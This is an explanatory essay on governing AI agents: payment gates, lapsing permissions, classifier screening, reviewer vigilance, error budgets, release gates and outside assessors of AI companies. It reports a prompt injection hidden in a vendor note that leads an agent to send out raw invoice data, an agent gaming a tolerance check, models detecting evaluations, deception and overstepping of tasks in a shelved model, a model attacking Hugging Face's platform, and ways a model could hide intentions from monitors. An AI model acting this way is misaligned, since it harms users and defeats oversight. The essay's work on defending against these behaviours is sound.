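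4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the verified facts. The rule might require that the order matches the invoice, that the goods have arrived, that the account is the one on file and, because the amount is over €5,000, that a named person has approved. The hub refuses anything the rule doesn't permit.
5. The hub makes the payment itself, or gives the agent a signed permission that covers only this payment.
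6. The hub records the decision and the evidence in a log. Each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of earlier ones, so changing an old entry invalidates all the later ones.

The agent can't fake a delivery, because it doesn't have the warehouse's signing key. It also can't use last month's delivery to justify a second payment, because the old statement has a different identifier. Since the rule is fixed, an auditor can rerun it on the same facts and get the same answer.

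But the hub verifies only that the warehouse signed, not that the goods arrived. In Salfeld-Nebgen's account, the whole scheme depends on the assumption that the sources are independent, which could easily fail in practice. If the company's agents can edit both the purchasing system and the supplier register, an agent could create a false order and a false supplier and collect two genuine signatures. The company would have to put those edits behind a gate too.

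### Permission that lapses

Facts can change between the check and the payment. The expiry times limit this risk but don't remove it. If a statement is valid for five minutes, the hub may rely on a fact that stopped being true almost five minutes earlier.

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) ties permission to the evidence behind it, so that permission lapses when the evidence stops applying. Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its tests under ordinary market conditions. If the market is then severely disrupted, the agent is the same and the test report is still authentic, but the report no longer covers the situation. The system can then cut the agent's position limits, require a person's approval or restrict the agent to making recommendations. It can restore the agent's authority later, but never above a ceiling that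 the owner has set.

To apply this to actions already under way, Shajari numbers each state of an agent's authority and calls the number an epoch. Suppose the agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and while the order waits in a queue, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit for the agent and the epoch becomes 42. In Shajari's design, the last checkpoint before the market compares the numbers and rejects the order, and the agent has to apply again under epoch 42. A process that treats everything in the queue as approved would still send the order.

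The invented company would need such a checkpoint at the point where it sends its daily batch of payments to the bank. If a manager lowers the agents' limit to €1,000 at noon, a €4,000 payment that the gate approved at 10 a.m. shouldn't go out with the 5 p.m. batch. A change can also affect one payment but not the agent's general authority, such as when the supplier's bank account changes that afternoon. Shajari adds an optional second version number for these cases, covering the conditions behind a particular action.

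All this works only if the system detects the change and can identify which permissions depended on the old facts. It won't respond, for example, if a fraudster alters a supplier's bank details unnoticed. The evidence is also thin so far. Shajari tested one prototype with a simulated broker. The gateway rejected outdated orders, but Shajari didn't evaluate the stronger mechanisms that would handle a change arriving while an order is going through. AID-Guard, one of many related designs that Shajari surveys, also rechecks an approved request just before it takes effect.

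*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a gate that can do more than approve or reject an action. It can also pause the action, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back an action already taken. For example, the gate could defer a payment until the goods arrive.

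Tallam also deals with agents that delegate to other agents. The last agent in a chain has only the permissions that everyone before it also has. Suppose a manager may approve payments up to €10,000, a planning agent may pay only approved suppliers, and the agent it instructs may pay up to €5,000. That last agent can then pay only approved suppliers, and only up to €5,000, even if someone hijacks it.

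### Permitted steps toward a forbidden result

Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the attestation gate doesn't stop an agent that splits a harmful goal into legitimate steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen without the agent planning it. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the request is wrong because of how the agent built the file several steps earlier.

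The proposed remedy is to record what the agent actually does, instead of relying on its own account, and to give each new file the history of the files it came from. Before anything leaves, software compares that history with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". The gate blocks everything except "allowed", so a gap in the record doesn't count as proof of safety. In tests, the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When used as a gate, it cut one agent's rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

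A gate needs some memory of what the agent has done. In Tallam's example, an agent that has read confidential material may not send anything outside the company for the rest of that session, although it could have done so before reading it. A gate that checks each request in isolation can't apply that rule.

### Approving first or reviewing later

Salfeld-Nebgen thinks collecting evidence is worth the burden for high-stakes actions, but perhaps not for routine ones. The company therefore has to decide which of its 100,000 daily actions must wait.

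In existing products, whether an action needs a check in advance depends mostly on whether someone can undo it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because version control lets people review the edits later. An AI classifier screens almost everything else in advance, including shell commands and anything outside the project. By default, it blocks actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data elsewhere, disabling logs and deploying to production.

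OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, instead uses the edge of an isolated workspace, called a sandbox, as its boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use within OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. A separate AI agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask a person in three. At three questions per 10,000 actions, the invented company's 12 reviewers would share 30 cases a day.

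Software practitioners draw similar lines. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 of them about permissions. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 56.1% would never grant administrator rights.

Still, a read-only action can do harm. Reading someone's bank records changes nothing in the bank's system, but no one can undo the disclosure. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, sorts actions by consequence and lists accessing private information alongside spending money, sending or publishing, and deleting.

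A rough rule can combine reversibility and consequence. Let *h* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *r* the share of that loss that later review would recover on average. If reviewers would catch the harm beforehand, approving first saves *hL*(1 − *r*) more than reviewing later. That is worth doing if it exceeds the extra cost of deciding in advance, which is mostly delay and reviewers' time. With *h* at 1 in 1,000 and invented losses:

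| Action | Loss if harmful | Recovered by later review | Gain from approving first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email a price list to every customer | €50,000 | None | €50.00 |
| Pay €8,000 | €8,000 | None | €8.00 |
| Pay €300 | €300 | None | €0.30 |
| Change a customer's address, with backups | €2,000 | 90% | €0.20 |

If deciding in advance costs €0.50 more per action, only the first two should wait. The small payment is just as irreversible as the large one, but too little is at stake. The result depends heavily on *h*, which varies between actions. If a particular €300 payment appears to have an 8% chance of being fraudulent, the gain rises to €24 and the payment should wait too.

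Somebody has to choose these values. Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that final authority over consequential actions belongs with the organization that authorizes them and bears the consequences, not with the model provider. In practice, the provider has a lot of influence through its defaults. For example, Claude Code comes with more than 20 blocking rules, which customers can edit but don't have to.

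Later review is also the only way to find some faults. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh report fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own kind of work. One task compared how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to compute averages for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the result fell within tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

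A gate that required a signed statement that the result was within tolerance would have received a true one. In another of the laboratory's tasks, the labels could have shifted by one video frame, because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. With this error, the code still runs and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment.

However, reviewing steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour. The company could review a sample of its agents' work this way, but not all of it.

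### Screening 100,000 actions

Software can check every action and send only the suspicious ones to people. Suppose 100 of the company's 100,000 daily actions are harmful. A screen that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions would produce 90 + 999 = 1,089 flags a day and miss 10 harmful actions. The reviewers can handle 4,320 cases a day at one minute each, so they could spend almost four minutes on each flag.

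If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the screen raises 90 + 4,995 = 5,085 flags a day, more than the reviewers can handle. If the gate holds flagged actions until someone reviews them, the backlog grows by 765 a day. If it lets the excess through, about 14 more harmful actions get past each day, assuming reviewers take cases in random order. The reviewers can keep up only if the false-alarm rate is no higher than about 4.2%.

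Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier in Claude Code. It has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs toward blocking, and the second reasons at more length about whatever the first has flagged. These are the results if the company's actions had the same error rates:

| Screen | Harmful caught | False alarms | Flags a day | Harmful missed | Share of flags that are harmful |
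| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First example | 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 10 | 8.3% |
| Second example | 90% | 5% | 5,085 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Claude Code, first stage only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 8,585 | 7 | 1.1% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 483 | 17 | 17% |

The first stage alone would send the reviewers twice as many cases as they can handle. The second removes about 8,100 flags a day and lets through ten more harmful actions. That is probably a good trade, but the 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases of agents overstepping, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

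The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. Salfeld-Nebgen takes the same precaution by not letting agents vouch for their own facts. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could still make a request that looks innocent, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which their reviewer doesn't check.

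### How well people judge requests

Flagged actions still need a decision, and people approve nearly all of agents' requests. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Its newest figure, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is 97%. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject plans more often, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presents to them.

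In the same announcement, Anthropic describes a more informative experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

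The testers also added almost nothing to the software. If a block from either had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the software alone. If the software had instead referred its 937 blocks to the testers for a final decision, and they had decided as they did in the study, they would have stopped only 137. People presumably look harder at a command they know has been flagged, but a company that sends flagged actions to tired reviewers could still end up with less protection than if it let the software refuse them.

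The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic was testing its own product. People did much better in two other studies. In Yan's study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven on average. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, participants refused 45% of the unsafe ones.

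One likely reason for the gap is that bad requests were rarer in Anthropic's study, where they appeared just once per session, than in the other two, where they made up 50% and 39% of requests. The tasks and people also differed, so the comparison can't show that rarity caused the gap. If this explanation is right, the company's reviewers would do better with a queue in which 8% of cases are harmful than with one in which 0.1% are.

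What people see makes a difference too. Hossain and colleagues compared four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

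Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, as the 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. If the company's reviewers matched the results from the best screen, they would approve about 22 of the 90 harmful actions that the first example screen flags each day. That screen misses another 10, so about 32 would go through. With the short description, the total would be about 60.

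Writing rules in advance may not help if people choose rules that postpone the decision. Yan asked another group to set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of the four kinds of consequence. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond its instructions. Overall, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action. Some of the actions that went beyond the agent's instructions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so participants may have wanted them. But 17 of the 23 people whom the agent asked for access to private messages said yes.

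People give more favorable accounts of how they review requests. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Passi and Singh argue that intervening works only if the person also knows what the system can and can't do, can observe what it is doing, and has real control over it. An approval button gives the person a chance to intervene, but not the other three. Anthropic has largely moved away from approval buttons. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions have used the automatic check by default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

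### What vigilance costs

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have an economic explanation for fading attention. The pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors get rarer, according to a summary of their result in the school's own publication, Knowledge at Wharton. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay is proportional to a reviewer's accuracy, the pay needed grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong.

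Suppose that properly checking a case takes a reviewer effort worth €0.50 and always reveals any error, while approving it unchecked takes no effort and reveals none. The company pays the reviewer an amount *R* for each correct decision. Checking raises the chance of a correct decision by *p*, the share of cases that are harmful, so it is worth the effort only if *pR* is at least €0.50. *R* therefore has to be at least €5 if one case in ten is harmful, and at least €500 if one in 1,000 is. The company would owe that amount for almost every case, because almost every decision would be correct even without checking, so a reviewer with 360 cases a day would earn €180,000 a day.

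Screening reduces this cost by concentrating the harmful cases. In the queue from the first example screen, where 8.3% of cases are harmful, *R* falls to about €6. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it is about €28, so false alarms reduce reviewers' attention as well as taking up their time. Better agents raise *R* because harmful actions become rarer. If only 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, the first screen would still raise 1,009 flags, nine of them for harmful actions, and *R* would be about €56. Knowledge at Wharton notes that a rational company might prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

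More elaborate pay schemes don't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on observed accuracy, the pay needed grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, though possibly much more slowly than 1/*p*. They propose planting known errors in a share *ρ* of cases and paying a bonus *b* for each one a reviewer catches. Looking then pays off if *ρb* is at least €0.50, however rare real errors are. With errors planted in 5% of cases and a bonus of €10, the company would pay at most €180 a day in bonuses per reviewer.

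This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones, which Yin and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in practice. Their model also leaves out conscience and professional pride, so the €180,000 doesn't predict actual salaries. Even without a bonus, the company could use planted errors to run its reviewer drill continuously.

### Features that depend on the kind of action

Several parts of this gate work because a payment is well defined. The agent can state the amount and recipient in advance, other systems can confirm the relevant facts, and the permission can cover exactly that payment. If the agent asked to renegotiate a supplier's contract, the hub could still check signatures, but no fixed rule would determine which terms are acceptable, and even the narrowest permission would have to cover weeks of emails and concessions.

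The screening calculation relies on actions being small. A large company might accept losing €5,100 a day to 17 missed harmful payments of €300 each, but it couldn't accept missing a single deletion of its whole customer database. Reviewers can also understand a small action in half a minute. Because small actions are numerous and alike, the company can measure error rates over thousands of them and hide test cases among them, which it couldn't do with something that happens twice a year.

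Refusing by default, blocking "unknown" cases, letting permission lapse and accepting 999 false alarms a day make sense only if refusing is safe. It is safe for most payments, but not for a half-finished transfer. The usefulness of the signed evidence and the log depends much less on the kind of action, since a record of who confirmed what helps even when nobody can refuse.

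## Designing the gates for deployments and organizations

Suppose the invented company wants to release a new version of the model behind all 200 of its agents, and sends the release through the same steps as a payment. Someone declares it, independent services supply evidence, a rule determines whether it is allowed, a hub grants permission and a log records the result. Each step is still useful for a release, though its content changes. For the company as a whole, the permission step mostly disappears, because a company rarely asks anyone for permission to keep operating.

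| Step | A payment | A release | An organization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declare | Amount, supplier and account | Model, prompts, tools, permissions, and the range of work | Claims about its own conduct |
| Gather evidence | Facts that other systems hold | A sample of behavior | Records and interviews, mostly from the organization itself |
| Decide | A fixed rule | Fixed minimums, then judgment | Several findings, each with its own remedy |
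| Permit | This payment, for a few minutes | A range of work, on conditions | Rarely anything to permit |
| Log | Who confirmed which fact | Also what the tests left out | Also what the reviewers couldn't see |

### Judging future behavior from a sample

The declaration for a release needs to set a boundary on what the agents may be used for, as well as list the model, prompts, tools and permissions. For example, it could say that the agents may pay approved suppliers up to €5,000 and answer refund requests in English and Polish. The amount and recipient fully describe a payment, but the list alone doesn't show what the agents in a release will do. With a boundary, testers know what to cover, and any use outside it counts as a new release.

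Signed evidence carries over well from single actions. A testing service can sign its results together with a fingerprint of the exact version it tested, so nobody can pass off last month's results as this month's. But while a signature on a payment confirms a fact about that payment, such as an order for €8,000, test results are only a sample from which somebody has to infer what the agents will do later.

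If the new version handles 3,000 test cases without a harmful action, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of its actions are harmful. The agents will take about 1.5 million actions before the next release, so almost 1,500 of those could still be harmful. To lower that limit to 15, the company would need about 300,000 test cases without a harmful action.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble future cases. If 1% of the coming actions involve a kind of invoice that the tests lack, and the agents get a fifth of those wrong, they will make 3,000 errors. Running more of the old tests wouldn't reveal these errors.

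Replaying real work can make tests more realistic. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations with a candidate model to estimate how it will behave after launch. OpenAI reports that this improved its risk estimates for models in the GPT-5 series and helped it find one fault, "calculator hacking", before release. For coding agents, the method simulates tool calls instead of running them on live systems. The invented company could replay last month's invoices this way without moving any money. But the replay would contain only last month's kinds of fraud, and it couldn't show how a supplier would have answered an email that the old version never sent.

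Models also often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A fixed rule can still set minimums for a release, such as no failures in a set of critical tests. People have to judge whether the tests resemble the work ahead, and a limited release can help them do that. If the company gives the new version to only two of its agents, it can watch 1,000 real actions a day. A version that does harm in 1 action in 100 would then do harm about 10 times a day, compared with 1,000 times a day in a full release.

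OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example of a release gate blocking a model. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. Checking one action at a time could hardly measure either tendency.

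OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the refusal delayed it by some weeks, and customers could keep using the models they had. The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes refuse to release its own product, but weaker evidence that the gate was in the right place or had the right standard, since OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision.

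A gate at release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the incident in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face's AI platform, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, adds that a misaligned model could try to corrupt its successor while only its developer was using it. On a smaller scale, if the invented company's engineers try out a new version with real bank credentials, the trial is already a deployment and needs its own gate.

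### Why approval can't be the end

In many organizations, oversight largely stops once a project is approved. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German agencies. Teams there consulted data protection or security units, which had veto rights, when something changed, such as a new feature or a new kind of data. The teams generally didn't treat governance as continuing after approval. Some interviewees also described "self-censorship", with teams shrinking a project before showing it to the reviewers.

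Six people who took the same kind of AI course can't represent all of public administration. But the pattern matches the company's release gate, which is triggered only when someone proposes a change.

Agents can change without anyone proposing a change. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a single audit is the wrong kind of check to rely on alone, because it happens once while the agents keep choosing new paths. He derives this from Ashby's law, but calls it a qualitative application, not a proof. Suppose the company tolerates 100 errors a day, and its agents make 50 on the day of release and 10 more on each later day as their stored notes go out of date. They pass the release review, exceed the limit from day 6, and are making 200 errors a day by the next review on day 15.

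Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments that use agents have to do much of the continuous oversight themselves, with some central coordination. Those departments know what a wrong invoice looks like. But the interviewees described staff outside the digital units as already overloaded and short of digital skills, so a company that gives them this work also has to give them time and training.

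### Error budgets

An error budget makes approval provisional. Telukunta and colleagues take the idea from the engineering of large online services and calculate the budget as

*B* = (1 − target) × number of decisions

With a 99.9% target and the company's 100,000 decisions a day, *B* is 100 failures. Breaches of policy, actions beyond an agent's task, actions based on invented facts and cost overruns all count as failures. As the budget runs down, more decisions go back to people, and the agents can gain autonomy only while enough of the budget remains.

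Suppose that by noon the agents have made 40,000 of the day's decisions and 70 errors. At that rate, they will make another 105 in the afternoon. The reviewers have half their daily capacity left, or 2,160 cases. Suppose also that 1,800 of the remaining 60,000 decisions are payments over €1,000, and that these account for three quarters of the expected errors. The company could then require approval for all of them:

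| What happens in the afternoon | Errors after noon | Errors that day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 105 | 175 |
| Reviewers check the 1,800 payments and catch every error | 26 | 96 |
| Reviewers check them and catch half the errors | 66 | 136 |
| The agents stop after about 17,000 more decisions | 30 | 100 |

Narrowing the agents' autonomy keeps the company within its budget only if reviewers catch about 95% of the errors in the work they review, far better than people did in the studies of approval prompts. Otherwise the company has to stop most of the afternoon's work or accept missing the target.

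The period the budget covers also matters. If the budget resets at midnight, the agents get their autonomy back even if the fault hasn't been fixed. With a budget of 3,000 failures over the previous 30 days, a bad day counts against them for a month. The budget also treats all failures alike, so losing the customer database counts the same as getting one address wrong. Severe failures need a separate limit, probably zero.

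The hardest part is counting errors. Undetected errors don't use up the budget, so a team can protect its agents' autonomy by looking less carefully. The count should therefore come from people outside the team, using something like Beer's audit channel. Suppose the 12 reviewers spend a whole day on a random sample of 4,320 actions and find four errors. The true number among that day's 100,000 actions could plausibly be from 25 to 237. If they do this on each of the 15 days between releases and find 65 errors, the range narrows to 77 to 128 a day, but the reviews take up all their time.

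A random sample can thus help the company decide on the next release, but not whether to reduce the AI's autonomy the same day. For that, the company needs software that counts the failures it can recognize immediately, such as duplicate payments, and it has to accept that this count will be too low.

Telukunta and colleagues present the link between budget and autonomy as new. Their three studies examine past failures, the tools on the market and the maturity of existing deployments, so none tests whether adjusting autonomy in this way reduces harm.

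### Reviewing an organization that isn't asking for anything

A few decisions at the top of an organization, such as starting to train a large model or buying a competitor, resemble requests. But most of what reviewers might want to change is ongoing practices that nobody submits for approval, such as bonuses that reward speed.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make claims about the safety of their work and that outside evaluators try to verify or refute them. This process could replace the declaration. For example, the invented company might claim that someone inspects every deployment's logs each week. A reviewer could check whether the inspections took place and whether any had led to a change.

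If the reviewer finds that the claim is false, shutting down the company's agents is rarely the right response. Suppose the agents take 100,000 actions a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A one-day shutdown prevents 100 harmful actions, but also 99,900 useful ones. The shutdown makes sense only if an average harmful action does about 1,000 times as much damage as a useful one does good. That can be true of a company whose agents control dangerous equipment. For a company whose agents mostly pay invoices, replacing the manager responsible for the inspections or stopping a single deployment makes more sense.

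The organization under review also controls most of the evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, disclosed that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results. METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how quickly the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the pace at around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the estimate.

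Companies sometimes have this control and still leave in what matters. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A statement like this takes little effort to add and helps readers judge how far to rely on the rest of the report.

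A company can only redact records that exist. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* discusses AI systems that rewrite their own code or training procedures. If a company switches off permanent logs to save money, each rewrite can make it impossible to trace an output back to a decision and a responsible person. Managers then have nothing to audit or report to the board.

Delaware law, which governs many US corporations, deals with part of this problem. Directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, or if they knowingly ignore warnings. This duty doesn't require them to understand the technology. Officers have a similar duty within their own areas. But plaintiffs have to show bad faith, and the courts dismissed such a claim against the directors of the software company SolarWinds after a major cyberattack. No court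 has yet applied the strictest version of the duty to self-modifying AI.

Even a complete log may lack the information a reviewer needs. Janssen describes one agent that reads confidential papers about a deal and another that sends messages to a trading desk. Each action is permitted. To establish whether confidential information reached the traders, a reviewer needs a record that the papers were classified as confidential and of whether the messages derived from them. Even a tamper-proof log of the two actions and their times would support only a suspicion. Janssen plans to test this by giving three groups of experts different kinds of record, but has not reported results.

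### Assessors, trustees, auditors and a delay

Frontier developers are trying several ways of overseeing themselves as organizations. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

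Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories it set beforehand, including customer data and model architectures, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Сизов (2026) quotes these terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The right to comment matters because redactions can cover most of the best evidence, as METR's study of Anthropic's pace shows.

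OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols covering areas such as disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation.

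OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, though he considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable. A narrow scope does let a small team finish reviewing one set of tests in six weeks. But the company helps choose the topic, so a fault elsewhere may go unexamined. Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least see what it didn't cover.

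In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, it would probably have to withdraw. He also thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

METR's funding partly answers the charge about independence. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Anthropic doesn't pay METR and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Friendships can still bias an unpaid reviewer. The charge about authority seems right. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but METR has no regulator behind it, so it can observe and publish but must leave intervention to others.

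Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can intervene, but only indirectly. It elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, as Fortune reported in October 2026 in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The trustees can therefore replace directors who neglect safety without losing money of their own. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it. Trustees also need to know when directors are neglecting safety, so METR's findings would make the trust more effective.

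In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to form internal safety teams. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against.

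In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. A training run is one of the few things at this level that a company can hold back as it would a payment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues.

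In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the six-week delay. Their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 6% of its length. The delay therefore does very little to slow AI down. Its value depends mainly on what Anthropic fixes in the meantime, which the estimate doesn't measure. Anthropic also set the condition and can decide when it has been met, so the delay is closer to a company holding back its own release than to an outsider refusing one.

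### Can governance sit inside the system it governs?

All of these arrangements rely partly on a company's willingness to restrain itself. Software raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In BLOG@CACM's *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, the engineer Rahul Chandel describes a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, where each new algorithm led to weeks of legal and compliance review. He proposes building the rules into the system so that it blocks an unlawful release or isolates a suspicious transaction without waiting for anyone.

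A commenter on the post calls this reckless, arguing that governance needs a separation of powers and that a system that governs itself is like a corporation that writes and enforces its own laws. The commenter adds that law and ethics require interpretation, which fixed code can't supply, and that nobody can audit decisions in real time if software makes them faster than people can read. On this view, turning oversight into an engineering problem would move power from regulators to whoever maintains the code.

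Chandel replied that people would still write the rules and the software would only apply them. He meant routine compliance, such as monitoring transactions, and wanted the system to stop and call a person whenever the stakes were high. His reply answers much of the objection. A payment gate that enforces a €5,000 limit within a fifth of a second is governance inside the system, and few people would want a committee to check each payment instead.

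But Chandel's original proposal went further than his reply, because it included systems that interpret changing policies without human mediation and adjust their own governance strategies. A payment system that raised its own limit because business was good would no longer be applying a rule people had written. He also says his systems proved more reliable than manual review, but gives no figures. The commenter is right about changes to the rules, although Chandel is right about applying them quickly.

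The same division is harder to make for a company, because executives both apply the rules and write many of them. The best argument for letting companies govern themselves is that outside bodies lack the staff to do it. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025 for all its tasks, while METR alone had 30 for a much narrower task. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn base salaries of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR.

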